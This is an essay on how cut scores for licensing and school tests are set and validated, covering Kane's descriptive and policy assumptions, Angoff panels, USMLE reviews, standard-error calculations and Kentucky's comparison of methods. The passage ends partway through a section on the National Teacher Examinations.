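# Validity arguments for cut scores, from licensing exams to AI capability thresholds

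## What a cut score claims and what can support it

A cut score is the point on a test's score scale where the decision changes. A candidate who reaches it gets the license, the diploma or the place on the course, and a candidate who falls one point short does not. In much of the literature, this point is called a passing score and choosing it is called standard setting. AI developers and the European Union have recently begun to draw similar lines. Extra safeguards or legal duties apply once a model shows a certain capability or its training has used a certain amount of computing power. Specialists in educational and psychological testing have argued for about fifty years over what could justify a cut score, but few people have yet applied their work to AI.

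Licensing exams are the simplest case. Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl explain in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification* (2025) that these exams are meant to protect the public from harm by ensuring that people entering an occupation are at least minimally competent. They cite a 2015 estimate that about 30 percent of American workers are in licensed occupations. Suppose one of these exams has 100 questions and the state licenses anyone who answers at least 65 correctly. The state needs a reason to choose 65 rather than 60 or 70. The fact that competent practitioners score higher than incompetent ones isn't enough, because it would support any of the three equally well.

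### The words and the number

Besides the cut score of 65, the state has decided on a performance standard, a description in words of how good is good enough. Michael Kane, then director of research at the National Conference of Bar Examiners, explained in The Bar Examiner (2002) that the performance standard describes the level of competence the test's purpose requires, and the cut score is a point on the scale that should separate people who have reached that level from people who have not. For a bar exam, the performance standard might read "ready to handle a routine matter for a client without close supervision", and the 65 is an attempt to express that phrase as a number.

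People can agree on a performance standard and still disagree about the cut score. In Kane's example, hardly anyone would object to requiring that a lifeguard be able to swim out some distance and return with an unconscious person, but people could disagree about how far, how fast, and how heavy the person should be. Kane thought that a vague performance standard did more harm than an imprecise cut score. A testing program can tolerate some doubt about the exact score if the standard is clear, but without a clear standard it has no basis for choosing even an approximate one.

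### How a panel arrives at 65

For most licensing exams, and nearly all multiple-choice ones, the testing program turns the written performance standard into a cut score by asking experts to judge the questions, usually with the Angoff method. The program convenes a panel of people who know the occupation. They agree on a description of the minimally qualified candidate, an imagined test taker who just meets the performance standard. Then they estimate, for each question, the chance that this candidate would answer correctly. The program averages the panelists' estimates for each question, and the sum of these averages is the recommended cut score.

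With three questions and three panelists it might go like this (the figures are invented):

| Question | Panelist A | Panelist B | Panelist C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

By this panel's estimates, minimally qualified candidates would average 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.8 correct answers. Nobody can score 1.8, so the program rounds up and requires two correct answers to pass. Question 3 is hard, and the low estimates for it lower the cut score. If all three questions had been as easy as question 1, the total would have been 2.4 and a candidate would have needed to answer all three correctly.

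On the 100-question exam, a panel whose estimates average 0.65 sets a cut score of 65 and a panel whose estimates average 0.60 sets one of 60, so a difference of 0.05 per question moves the cut score by five points. Individual panelists differ by far more than that. *Setting Passing Scores*, a 1996 teaching module by Cizek, prints the ratings that 13 panelists gave to a ten-question test. In the first round, their estimates ranged from 57 percent correct for the most lenient panelist to 82 percent for the most demanding. In the second round (programs often let panelists compare ratings between rounds), the range was 63 to 79 percent, and the panel's average of 73.8 percent became a cut score of 8 out of 10.

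William Angoff's main proposal, in the 1971 passage that Cizek reprints, was cruder. He suggested deciding for each question whether the "minimally acceptable person" would get it right, and giving one point for yes and none for no. The version with probabilities, which became the Angoff method, was in a footnote.

Its weakness is that panelists have to guess how an imagined candidate would perform. Kane pointed out in The Bar Examiner that this person is an abstraction and that an exam question is not a sample of legal practice. For licensing exams he preferred methods in which panelists judge the work of real candidates. In the contrasting-groups method, for example, panelists sort candidates into those who clearly meet the performance standard and those who do not, and the program sets the cut score where it best separates the two groups.

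### Kane's two assumptions

A state that uses a cut score to grant licenses relies on two claims, whatever method produced the score. Kane (1994), in *Validating the Performance Standards Associated with Passing Scores*, described them as assumptions that anyone interpreting a cut score has to make.

The descriptive assumption is that the cut score corresponds to the performance standard. People who score above the cut score are likely to meet the standard, and people who score below it are not likely to. A few exceptions do not refute this assumption, because it is a claim about likelihood. The policy assumption is that the performance standard is reasonable for the purpose of the decision.

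Either assumption can be false while the other is true. If 65 separated the ready from the unready almost perfectly, but "ready" meant able to argue an appeal before a supreme court, the descriptive assumption would be true and the policy assumption false, since the public does not need that ability from every new lawyer. If the performance standard described exactly what clients need, but half of the people who scored between 65 and 70 could not meet it, the policy assumption would be true and the descriptive assumption false, since 65 would be the wrong cut score for that standard.

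Data can test the descriptive assumption fairly directly, because it is a claim about which people fall on which side of a line. A program could give the exam to new lawyers whose supervisors had judged their work against the performance standard. If most of those scoring in the low 60s were doing adequate work, a cut score of 65 would be too high. Even this check requires a value judgment. Cizek reports that Samuel Livingston and Michael Zieky suggested putting the cut score where exactly half of the test takers are qualified, which makes sense if licensing an unqualified person is about as bad as turning away a qualified one. Someone who worries more about harm to clients would want the score at which 80 or 90 percent are qualified, and would set a higher cut score from the same data.

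The policy assumption is mostly a value judgment. Facts can help support it, but how much they help depends on what the test is for. Kane observed that if a job regularly involves lifting 50 pounds, a rule that new employees must be able to lift 50 pounds does not look arbitrary. Facts give much less support to a standard for a high school graduation test in mathematics. Future engineers need trigonometry and perhaps calculus, many adults get along with little more than arithmetic, and no particular risk is tied to any one level. Kane concluded that a performance standard is easiest to defend when it rests on a well-defined real-world requirement and when failing to meet it creates a specific danger.

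The practice of law falls in between. Researchers can find out which tasks new lawyers perform and which mistakes hurt clients, but not how much harm the public should accept in exchange for cheaper or more plentiful lawyers. Kane left it to policymakers to weigh public protection, the rights of candidates, and the availability and cost of professional services.

### Procedural, internal and external evidence

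Kane describes three kinds of evidence a program can use to check the two assumptions. Procedural evidence shows whether the procedure suited the purpose of the decision, internal evidence shows whether the results are consistent with one another, and external evidence shows how the results compare with outside criteria.

Procedural evidence shows that suitable, properly trained people set the cut score by a documented method. Specialists disagree about who should sit on the panel. Cizek reports that Richard Jaeger wanted it to represent every group with a legitimate interest in the outcome, while others would admit only experts in the subject. Cizek's compromise was to choose interested parties who know both the subject and the candidates. Procedural evidence is more useful for discrediting a cut score than for supporting it. If none of the panelists had ever supervised a beginner, or if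 they never settled what a minimally qualified candidate looks like, there is little reason to trust their cut score of 65. Following proper procedure gives reason to take the 65 seriously, but another panel, just as well run, might have produced 60.

Internal evidence concerns the consistency of the panelists' judgments. It includes whether panelists give low estimates to the questions that candidates find hard, whether they agree with one another, and whether a second panel would set a similar cut score. A program can use these data to estimate the standard error of the cut score, which is roughly how much the score would change with other panelists or other questions. If the standard error were five or six points, the judgments would give little reason to prefer a cut score of 65 to one of 60.

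Panelists can agree and still be wrong. Thirteen experienced lawyers may share the same inflated idea of what a beginner can do. They may also agree because they have talked. Cizek cites Anne Fitzpatrick's conclusion, drawn from research on social influence, that when people already lean toward one position, discussion tends to push them further that way, and that subjective judgments are especially prone to this. The gap between the most and least demanding of Cizek's 13 panelists shrank from 25 points to 16. This may have happened because they came to understand the task better or because they didn't want to stand out, and the ratings alone can't show which.

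External evidence comes from outside the panel, and includes cut scores from other methods, results on other tests, and people's later performance at work. A criterion is an outside measure of what the decision is about. For a medical exam, it might be the quality of a doctor's care. External evidence can expose mistakes shared across the panel that internal evidence would miss.

External evidence also has problems. If a different method gives 58 instead of 65, the program knows that the two methods disagree but not which one to believe. If the criterion is a supervisor's opinion, it is another judgment, and Cizek warns that a program should examine it as closely as the exam. A licensing board also cannot observe the later work of the people it failed, because they cannot practice without a license. And competence usually rises gradually with the score, with no visible jump at 65. Kane later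 proposed using empirical data to find upper and lower bounds for a reasonable cut score. Blömeke and Gustafsson summarize this proposal in *Standard Setting in Education* (2017), along with his view that no single "correct" cut score exists.

### One test, two cut scores

A test's quality does not justify its cut score, although programs often defend cut scores this way. Suppose that two states use the same 100-question licensing exam, but one sets the passing score at 60 and the other at 65. The evidence about the test is the same in both states. The questions cover the same duties, graders make equally few errors, candidates who take the exam twice get similar scores, and high scorers turn out to be better practitioners than low scorers. All of this evidence is favorable, but an auditor could not use it to determine which state chose the better cut score.

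If two states use the same exam but one sets the cut score at 60 and the other at 65, they will make different decisions about everyone who scores between 60 and 64. If 120 of 1,000 test takers score in that range, the first state licenses those 120 and the second turns them away. A strong correlation between scores and later performance is a reason to expect that someone with 64 will do better than someone with 54, but it doesn't show whether someone with 64 will do well enough to be licensed.

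Kane opened his article in The Bar Examiner with a real case of this from medicine. In June 1998 the US National Institutes of Health lowered the body mass index at which an adult counts as overweight from 28 to 25, or from about 170 pounds to about 155 for a person five feet six inches tall. Under the new definition, 29 million more Americans counted as overweight, with no change in their weight. Bathroom scales were as accurate as before, so their accuracy could not support choosing 25 over 28. The institutes relied instead on evidence linking higher weight to illness.

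Shepard wrote in *Standard Setting Issues and Methods*, a 1980 review, that a good test permits valid distinctions between people well above the cut score and people well below it. Close to the cut score, where all 120 candidates are, the pass-fail distinction has poor validity because it divides a continuum, and the people on either side are practically the same.

The state needs a validity argument, a chain of claims from the score to the decision with evidence for each claim. For the bar exam, the claims might be that the graders scored the answers correctly, that the score reflects what the candidate knows about the whole field and not just these 100 questions, that this knowledge matters in practice, that people who score 65 or more meet the performance standard, and that the standard suits the decision to license. Evidence about the test supports the first three claims. The last two,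 Kane's descriptive and policy assumptions, need their own evidence. Blömeke and Gustafsson report that Hans Anand Pant, Simon Tiffin-Richards and Petra Stanat applied Kane's approach to the German school assessment system, with a test of English as a foreign language as their example, and identified the cut scores as the weakest link.

The validity of a cut score also depends on what the exam measures. If the exam measured handwriting, no cut score would make it a sound basis for licensing lawyers.

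### What the professional standards require

American testing specialists share a rulebook, *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) produces it jointly with the American Psychological Association (APA) and the American Educational Research Association (AERA). The rulebook's chapter *Validity* describes validation as "constructing and evaluating arguments for and against the intended interpretation" of scores, which is close to Kane's view. Four standards in the 2014 edition bear most directly on cut scores in licensing.

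- Standard 5.21: a program whose score interpretations involve a cut score should clearly document the rationale for it and the procedures that produced it.
- Standard 5.22: where the cut score rests on people's direct judgments of questions or performances, the program should design the process so that they can bring their knowledge and experience to bear in a reasonable way.
- Standard 5.23: where it is feasible and appropriate, sound data on how test performance relates to relevant criteria should inform cut scores that mark off categories with distinct meanings.
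- Standard 11.16: the level that a credentialing test requires should depend on the knowledge and skills that the occupation calls for, and a program should not adjust it to control how many people pass.

Standards 5.21 and 5.22 cover procedural evidence. Standard 5.23 covers external evidence but has a large exception, since a licensing board can fairly say it has no data on how people it never licensed would perform in practice. A board could therefore satisfy all three standards without any external check on its cut score.

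Standard 11.16 concerns the policy assumption and rules out a motive with a long history in licensing, restricting entry to the trade. Margolis and colleagues note that the European guilds of the 1200s to 1400s set entry rules more to control their trade than to guarantee competence, and critics still see some modern licensing as a barrier against newcomers. A board violates the standard if it raises the cut score from 60 to 65 because the state has too many lawyers, but not if it does so because clients are suffering. Even in the second case, the standard doesn't specify how much knowledge is enough.

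None of this is new in substance. Cizek counted six references to standard setting in the 1985 edition. *Standard setting II* (2025), another teaching module, reprints Standard 4.19 from the 1999 edition, which already required programs to document the rationale and procedures behind a cut score. Standard 2.15 of that edition also called for an estimate of the percentage of test takers who would get the same classification on two administrations of a test. Unlike most evidence about a test, this percentage depends on the cut score, but it is a poor guide to where the cut score should be. A state could raise it to nearly 100 percent by licensing everyone who scores 10 or more, because almost all test takers would pass both times.

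The 2014 edition is still in force, and the three organizations' download page lists no later one. In June 2024 the organizations appointed a committee to revise the 2014 edition (AERA, *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards*, 2024). AERA's 2026 program includes a session inviting comments on the revision, with credentialing among the topics.

### Arbitrary, or a matter of judgment

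Some specialists have doubted that any evidence could justify a cut score. The best known is Gene Glass, whose 1978 article started a lasting controversy. In an earlier version, *Standards and Criteria* (1976), he wrote that nobody could determine such standards "other than arbitrarily". He had met one expert who always required two-thirds of answers to be correct because he was a "liberal guy", another who required 70 percent, and a third who was proud of requiring 90 percent.

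Glass's best evidence came from two items on a reading test that measured the same narrow skill, recognizing a word with "ir" in it. Among second graders, 56 percent could pick out "firm" and 88 percent could pick out "girl". A rule that pupils must get 8 out of 10 such questions right would therefore mean quite different things depending on which words the test maker chose. Glass called the language of performance standards "pseudo-quantification".

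The Angoff method partly addresses this. Panelists rate each question separately, so a test full of harder words like "firm" should get a lower cut score than a test full of easier words like "girl". But the ratings still depend on the panel's judgment of what a minimally qualified candidate can do, and Glass could ask what that judgment is based on.

The standard reply, which James Popham gave in 1978 and most specialists adopted, is that a cut score has to be a matter of judgment but need not be capricious. Shepard accepted the distinction but denied that it answered Glass's objection, because even careful judges introduce error. She also argued that a flawed cut score is better than none only if someone is going to make pass-fail decisions anyway and the benefits outweigh the harm of misclassifying people. Licensing boards have to pass or fail each candidate, but someone evaluating a school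 curriculum can report scores without a cut.

Those who carried on setting cut scores mostly gave up the idea that there was a true number to discover. Cizek drew the consequence most clearly, borrowing the legal idea of due process to define standard setting as "the proper following of a prescribed, rational system of rules or procedures" that ends in a number. On this view, a candidate who fails with a 64 is like a defendant who loses a properly conducted trial. She has grounds for complaint only if the board broke its rules or the rules were irrational. An advantage of this view is that boards can follow a procedure and outsiders can inspect it. It is also accurate about the panel's limits, because the panel's number is only a recommendation until a body with authority adopts it.

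Kane asked for more than due process. He wrote in The Bar Examiner that validating the decision means showing that the cut score reflects the performance standard and that the performance standard suits the decision. A flawless procedure is only part of that case, because a well-run panel can settle on a level that has little to do with what clients need. Due process does not rule out this failure, which seems the stronger reason to prefer Kane's view. But his requirement is much harder to meet, and few boards could produce evidence for setting the cut score at 65 rather than 64.

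If there is no single correct cut score, a board may need to show only that a score of 65 lies within the range the evidence can support. If 60 is also in that range, choosing between them is a policy decision, and the board should defend it as one instead of attributing it to the panel's calculations.

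## Medical licensing panels: what sound procedure and agreement can show

Most doctors who want to practice in the United States take the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), a series of tests called Steps. According to the USMLE (2025) announcement, the examination's Management Committee met in June 2025 and raised the cut score on Step 2 Clinical Knowledge from 214 to 218, starting on July 1. A candidate who scored 216 in June passed, and one who scored 216 in July failed. (The program calls its cut score a "passing standard".)

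The new cut score was based on an Angoff exercise. Such exercises yield a good deal of procedural and internal evidence, and licensing programs often have little other evidence for the exact position of a cut score.

### Recruiting the panel

For the 2025 review, USMLE used panels of physicians and educators who had no affiliation with the program. The panels met in March and April. Outsiders have less reason to defend the existing cut score, but a program still needs some other basis for choosing which outsiders to invite.

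The requirements that Margolis and colleagues cite are close to Cizek's compromise of choosing interested parties who know the subject and the candidates. But those parties often want different things. Experienced practitioners may prefer a high cut score because it keeps competitors out, while educators may prefer a low one because their students' results reflect on them. Recently licensed doctors may want newcomers to face the same hurdle they did, or may want to abolish the exam. One recommendation is to recruit equal numbers from all three groups.

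The Medical Council of Canada (MCC) published an unusually full report on how it chose panelists for one of its exams. In December 2012 it emailed individuals and groups around the country, who nominated more than 60 physicians. Each nominee filled in a demographic form, which staff used to choose 18 people and divide them into two panels. The report reprints the invitation and the form, so outsiders can check whether the council sought a particular kind of doctor.

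### Panelists who don't know the content

The dispute over who belongs on a panel is sharpest when potential panelists could not answer many of the questions themselves. Patients have the largest stake in a medical license, which is a reason to give them seats, but they can't estimate the chance that a new doctor will choose the right drug for a rare infection. Physicians have the same problem to a lesser degree, because a licensing exam covers all of medicine and most experts know one part of it. A psychiatrist on the panel may not have thought about kidney disease for 20 years.

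In a conference paper by Margolis, Clauser and colleagues (2015), panelists answered 45 questions and then gave Angoff ratings for them. The ratings were significantly lower for the questions that the panelists had got wrong. People seem to assume that what they find hard is hard for everyone. In another conference paper, Clauser and Hambleton (2014) concluded that requiring panelists to rate every question can lower the cut score for this reason. If a panelist doesn't know the material in 20 of 100 questions and rates each of those 0.1 too low, that panelist's total drops by two points, though the candidates and the performance standard haven't changed.

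Physiology News reports that on mixed panels, specialists often see questions from their own discipline as easier and more essential than other panelists do, which would push the cut score up. These biases could cancel out on a balanced panel, but a program shouldn't assume they will.

Kane suggested that panelists rate only the questions they are qualified to judge, which leaves gaps in the ratings that the program must adjust for statistically. Margolis and colleagues would instead represent the public's interests through the instructions to panelists or through the body that approves the cut score. USMLE's Management Committee, for example, includes public members. This seems better, because a patient can have a well-founded opinion about how much risk is acceptable, which the policy assumption covers, without being able to estimate the percentage of beginners who will answer a given question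 correctly.

### Training, practice and the record

Most physicians who join a panel have never set a cut score. Margolis and colleagues consider training and practice at least as important as collecting the ratings. Panelists should study the purpose and structure of the exam, then answer a set of questions without the answer key and under the same time limit as candidates. They need to estimate how a minimally qualified candidate *would* do, but can easily slip into estimating how one *should* do. Doctors licensed long ago are especially likely to expect too much, while panelists who don't realize how hard candidates prepare may expect too little.

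Zieky and Perie, in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, give similar advice for school tests. They recommend 10 to 15 panelists and expect a meeting to last at least two full days. They say the trainer should explain how the program will combine individual judgments into one number, let panelists practice on sample questions, and check that everyone understands the task before the real ratings begin, for instance with an evaluation form.

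Their list of what to document includes:

- why the program chose the method
- the qualifications of the panelists and of the people who ran the exercise
- the training the panelists received and the steps they followed
- any data the panelists saw
- every panelist's ratings at every stage
- the panelists' evaluation forms
- the reasons for any later adjustment by policymakers

Zieky and Perie advise managers to imagine that someone will have to reconstruct and defend the whole study long after the participants have forgotten it. The ratings from every stage are probably the most valuable record to keep. If a program keeps only the final ratings, nobody can later tell whether the panelists agreed from the start or only after discussion.

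### The committee's decision

The Sheriff of Sodium's *How is the USMLE passing score set?* (2024), a medical blog post, describes the USMLE exercise, in which panelists share their opinions on how difficult each question is and see how real candidates performed on it. The resulting cut score then goes to the Management Committee.

The committee also considers trends in performance, the precision of scores, and surveys of state licensing representatives, residency program directors, medical school faculty and examinees on whether the current cut score is appropriate. USMLE reviews each Step every three to four years. The committee raised the Step 3 cut score from 198 to 200 at the start of 2024. After panels met in September and October of that year, however, USMLE left the Step 1 cut score unchanged.

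The committee's discretion is legitimate because the policy assumption is partly a value judgment, but it also allows reasons unrelated to competence to influence the cut score. Margolis and colleagues say that a governing body may compare expected pass rates with those of earlier years, because a sudden change could undermine public confidence. But they say pass rates can't justify moving the cut score outside the range of minimal competence. They also cite a 1989 finding that licensing programs often lowered their cut scores when professionals were in short supply.

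Retakes complicate the decision further. A candidate slightly below the performance standard might have a 30 percent chance of passing on any one attempt. If the attempts are independent and the candidate learns nothing in between, the chance of passing at least once in three tries is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. A committee might raise the cut score to offset this. But if the panelists already accounted for retakes in their ratings, the committee would be correcting for them twice, so it needs to know what the trainers told the panelists about retakes.

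### The standard error of the cut score

Along with the recommended cut score, the committee should learn how much that score would have changed with a different panel. Suppose eight panelists rate a 100-question exam separately, and their individual cut scores (the totals of their estimates) are 58, 61, 63, 64, 66, 67, 69 and 72. The panel recommends the mean, 65.

The panelists' distances from the mean are 7, 4, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and 7, and their squares add up to 140. Dividing by 7, one fewer than the number of panelists, gives a variance of 20. The standard deviation is the square root of 20, or 4.47 points, which is roughly how far a typical panelist is from the mean.

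The committee cares less about individual panelists than about the average of eight. When quantities are independent, the variance of their total is the sum of their variances, so the total of eight panelists' cut scores has a variance of 8 × 20 = 160. The average is the total divided by 8, which divides the variance by 8², or 64. That leaves 160 / 64 = 2.5, and the square root of 2.5 is a standard error of 1.58 points. The shorter formula is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of panelists:

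4.47 / √8 = 1.58

If the program repeated the exercise with many other panels of eight, about two-thirds of their cut scores would lie within 1.6 points (one standard error) of the long-run average. Panels would rarely set a cut score of 65 if that average were 60, but they often would if it were 64. The program would need 32 panelists to halve the standard error. The calculation treats the questions as fixed, and a new set of questions would add more variation.

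### How discussion breaks the calculation

The variances add up this way only if the panelists' errors are independent, meaning that knowing one panelist's error doesn't help predict another's. That is plausible when eight people rate questions in separate rooms, but not once they discuss their ratings. In Paragon Testing's *Standard Setting Panels*, a panelist describes lively debates in which the "prevailing ethos" was to reach a common understanding by the final recommendation, although panelists could keep their original ratings.

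If all eight panelists move halfway toward the group's average after a discussion, their cut scores become 61.5, 63, 64, 64.5, 65.5, 66, 67 and 68.5. The mean is still 65, but the standard deviation falls to 2.24 and the formula's standard error halves to 0.79. The recommendation is no more precise, though, because it is the same number the panel would have given without the discussion, and it would vary just as much from one panel to the next.

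The real error can even increase. Suppose a forceful cardiologist pulls one panel's cut score up and a lenient dean pulls another's down, so that whole panels drift from the long-run average with a standard deviation of 2 points. The spread within a panel doesn't show this drift, because its members have moved together. If the remaining differences between panelists are as large as in the original example, the true standard error is √(2² + 1.58²), or about 2.55. Adding panelists would reduce the 1.58 but not the 2.

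A program could calculate the standard error from the ratings panelists make before they discuss them. *The influence of performance data on awarders' estimates in Angoff awarding meetings* describes this sequence in some vocational exams from the British exam board OCR, where panelists make their first estimates alone at home and discuss them later at a meeting. These first ratings are independent, but panelists make them before hearing each other's arguments, so the standard error doesn't exactly measure the precision of the final cut score.

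The better solution is to convene a second panel that has no contact with the first. Suppose the two panels recommend 65 and 69, which average to a combined cut score of 67. The standard deviation of two numbers is their difference divided by √2, here 2.83, and this is the standard error for a single panel. Dividing by √2 again, because the combined score averages two panels, gives a standard error of 2 for the combined score, half the difference between the panels.

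Half the difference between the two panels' recommendations is a reasonable estimate of the error because it includes the effects of each panel's discussion, but it is very rough. With only two panels, a conventional 95 percent confidence interval would extend about 25 points on either side of 67, too wide to be useful for a decision. If both panels had recommended 67, the estimated error would be zero, which would not be credible. Margolis and colleagues recommend repeating the exercise with several panels if the program can afford it. Even then, panels that share a trainer, instructions and performance data may all be wrong in the same direction.

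### Checking one panelist against the questions

Panelists can agree on the total while seriously disagreeing about individual questions. In this invented example, two panelists rate four questions, and the last column gives the share of candidates near the cut score who actually answered each question correctly.

| Question | Panelist A | Panelist B | Actual share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
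| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Total | 2.40 | 2.40 | 2.40 |

Both panelists arrive at a cut score of 2.4, so they agree perfectly. But panelist B rates the easiest question as the hardest and the hardest as the easiest. B's total is right by accident, and we have no reason to expect it to be right on another set of questions. A program can catch this by comparing each panelist's ratings with actual difficulty. The program might then retrain B or check whether B understood the task.

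This check shows whether panelists can tell hard questions from easy ones, but not whether they expect the right amount from a beginner. Suppose a severe panel's ratings put 100 questions in the correct order of difficulty and produce a cut score of 75. The program tests the ratings against the results of candidates who scored about 75. Those candidates answered about 75 percent of the questions correctly, so the ratings will match their results well. A lenient panel with the same ordering and a cut score of 60 would match the results of candidates who scored about 60 just as well. Both panels pass the check, so the program still has to choose between 60 and 75.

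### Panelists who saw false data

Real panels often do badly on this check. In *Judges' Use of Examinee Performance Data in an Angoff Standard-Setting Exercise*, Brian Clauser, Mee and Baldwin (2009) note that experts have considerable difficulty making accurate Angoff judgments unless they can see how candidates performed. Some specialists consider this a fatal flaw in the method, since a panel that needs the data may have little knowledge of its own to add. Others think experts can reasonably combine the data with their own judgment.

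In 2002 Brian Clauser, David Swanson and Polina Harik analyzed how training and performance data affect Angoff ratings, using a statistical technique that separates variation due to severe or lenient panelists from variation due to particular questions. Margolis and colleagues list that analysis among the studies that raise doubts about how meaningful the ratings are. In an experiment published in 2009, Clauser, Harik and colleagues asked panelists to rate questions independently, discuss their differences and then revise their ratings. The discussion increased agreement among the panelists but did not bring their ratings closer to the actual results of candidates near the cut score.

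Clauser, Mee and Baldwin tested whether panelists weigh performance data against their own knowledge or simply follow them. In two studies, panelists for a medical licensing exam rated the questions, received data on how candidates had done, and could then revise their ratings. The data were real for some questions and falsified for others. In both studies, the panelists changed their ratings substantially whether or not the data were accurate.

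If the panelists had been drawing on their own knowledge of beginners, they should have resisted the false figures more than the true ones, but they followed both to a similar degree. A program could therefore get excellent agreement because its panelists all followed the same wrong data. Suppose a clerical error makes ten questions look 30 percentage points easier than they are, and all eight panelists move their ratings halfway toward the false figures. Each panelist's total rises by 10 × 0.15 = 1.5 points. The panelists are now closer together and the standard error is smaller, but the cut score is further from where their own judgment would have put it.

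Even correct data can mislead panelists. The OCR panels see the percentage of all candidates who answered each question correctly, and most candidates on a typical licensing exam are better than minimally qualified. If every panelist copied those percentages, the recommended cut score would equal the candidates' average score, and roughly half of them would fail, whatever the performance standard required.

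Working panels don't appear to simply copy the performance data they are shown. Researchers compared cut scores before and after panelists saw performance data in 18 independent panels for three exams in a medical licensing program. In every panel, the cut score changed significantly and the panelists moved closer together, but the final cut scores showed no systematic pattern. The researchers took this as a sign that panelists weren't just adjusting their judgments to match the data. The finding is less reassuring about whether panelists would notice errors in the data, because none of the figures had been deliberately falsified, and panelists could have trusted every figure without the cut scores moving in a consistent direction.

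So agreement among panelists who have seen the same data is weak evidence for the descriptive assumption. It rules out some failures, such as panelists each understanding the performance standard differently. But if eight panelists all follow the same figure, their agreement does not independently confirm it. Agreement before they saw the data counts for more, though there may not be much of it on difficult questions.

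### Procedural or internal?

Kane treats the standard error as internal evidence because it comes from the consistency of the ratings. Margolis and colleagues describe it as procedural evidence that the process was reasonable and list it among the sources that can support the policy assumption. The difference is partly one of labels, since a cut score that would hardly change if the program repeated the exercise does reflect well on the procedure. But a program shouldn't count the same standard error of 1.58 points twice, as both procedural and internal evidence.

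The standard error seems to give less support to the policy assumption, since eight surgeons could agree within a point on a standard that psychiatrists don't need to meet. In a book chapter on evaluating the standard-setting process, Reckase adds "conceptual coherence" to Kane's three types of evidence.

### A framework for gathering the evidence

These problems persist partly because programs have relied on custom. Katz observes in *Standard Setting Panelist Cognition* that the literature is full of practical rules of thumb, none based on detailed knowledge of what panelists think about when they make judgments.

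In "Standard Setting: A Cognitive and Social Model", a 2025 chapter in NCME's *Educational Measurement*, Steve Ferrara, Susan Davis-Becker, Priya Kannan and Katherine Reynolds try to fill this gap. According to Margolis and colleagues, the chapter sets out hypotheses about how task features, cognitive processes, judgmental heuristics (mental shortcuts) and cognitive biases influence panelists' judgments. It then offers a framework for designing the workshop and systematically collecting evidence about the validity of the cut score. A program that used the framework would decide what evidence it needed before the panel met, instead of searching its files afterward for favorable evidence.

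The rating form is a task feature that can considerably affect a medical panel's cut score. In *Standard setters' challenge in defining criteria*, the same 15 panelists produced a cut score of 61.8 with one format and 66.1 with another. Panelists may also take a mental shortcut and assume that a question is hard because they got it wrong. To check for this, a program could record which questions each panelist missed and compare the ratings.

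Feldberg's *An Experimental Study of Standard Setting Methods for Diagnostic Profiles* shows why a program should also vary the materials. Panelists looked at profiles of the skills that students had mastered. The cut point changed with the range of mastery the profiles covered, but barely with the number of profiles panelists saw. Repeating the exercise with identical materials would have produced consistent results and missed this effect. A licensing program could run the same kind of test on its performance data by altering a few figures in the practice round, recording who questioned them, and correcting them before the real ratings began.

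## One test, several methods: cut scores in Kentucky and on the National Teacher Examinations

Kentucky introduced a new set of school tests, the Kentucky Core Content Test, in 2000. The 18 tests covered six subjects at elementary, middle and high school level. Each needed cut scores to divide students into four levels: novice, apprentice, proficient and distinguished. The state's education department found cut scores by three methods and used all three sets of results to inform its final choice. Green, Trimble and Lewis reported the results in 2003, and Linn (2003) tabulated them in *Performance Standards*.

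### Three methods on 18 tests

In the bookmark method, panelists get a booklet of the test's questions ordered from easiest to hardest. Each panelist places a bookmark where a student who just meets the performance standard would no longer be likely (often defined as a two-thirds chance) to answer correctly, and that position determines the cut score. In the Jaeger-Mills method, panelists read real students' answers to the whole test and assign each student's work to a level. The testing program then calculates the cut score from the scores of the work near the boundary between two levels. In the contrasting-groups method, judges, usually the students' teachers, sort the students into levels without using the test.

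The table shows the percentage of students at the proficient level or above under each method, for five of the tests and on average. A higher percentage means a lower cut score. The last column shows the cut score that a committee of teachers recommended after considering all three results.

| Test | Bookmark | Jaeger-Mills | Contrasting groups | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary reading | 56.5 | 15.3 | 29.4 | 57.2 |
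| Middle school reading | 61.0 | 10.5 | 22.7 | 51.0 |
| Middle school mathematics | 19.8 | 17.7 | 25.9 | 25.2 |
| High school mathematics | 10.9 | 10.9 | 25.9 | 26.3 |
| High school science | 19.0 | 2.6 | 30.9 | 27.3 |
| Average of all 18 tests | 34.8 | 12.4 | 25.8 | 33.3 |

Most middle school students were proficient in reading under the bookmark method, compared with about one in ten under Jaeger-Mills. That gap of 50.5 percentage points was the largest, and the smallest was 8.2 points, in middle school mathematics.

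Jaeger-Mills was the strictest method, or tied for strictest, on 17 of the 18 tests. Across the tests, the contrasting-groups percentages ranged from 19.5 to 33.5, and the bookmark percentages from 10.9 to 61.0. The contrasting-groups percentages may have varied less because teachers compare students with their classmates, which would make roughly the same share look proficient in every subject.

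### How the committees combined the results

The committees, which Linn calls synthesis panels, sent their recommendations to the State Board of Education. On 16 of the 18 tests, their cut score classed more students as proficient than the average of the three methods did. The percentage of students they classed as proficient was closest to the bookmark result on 12 tests, closest to the contrasting groups result on six, and never closest to the Jaeger-Mills result. On six tests they were more lenient than all three methods, though by less than one point.

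High school mathematics is the only test on which two methods matched exactly. The bookmark and Jaeger-Mills methods both put 10.9 percent of students at proficient or above. The committee recommended a cut score that put 26.3 percent there, close to the contrasting-groups result. It may have found a fault in the other two exercises, or it may have thought that 10.9 percent was too low. The percentages fit both explanations, so an outsider would need the committee's reasons to judge its choice.

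### The National Teacher Examinations

A cut score on the National Teacher Examinations decided whether prospective teachers could enter the profession. In *A Comparison of Three Methods for Establishing Minimum Standards on the National Teacher Examinations*, Cross, Impara and colleagues (1984) compared three methods of setting cut scores on the 120-question mathematics test and the 150-question elementary education test. For each test, 15 teacher educators formed three panels of five, and each panel used one method.

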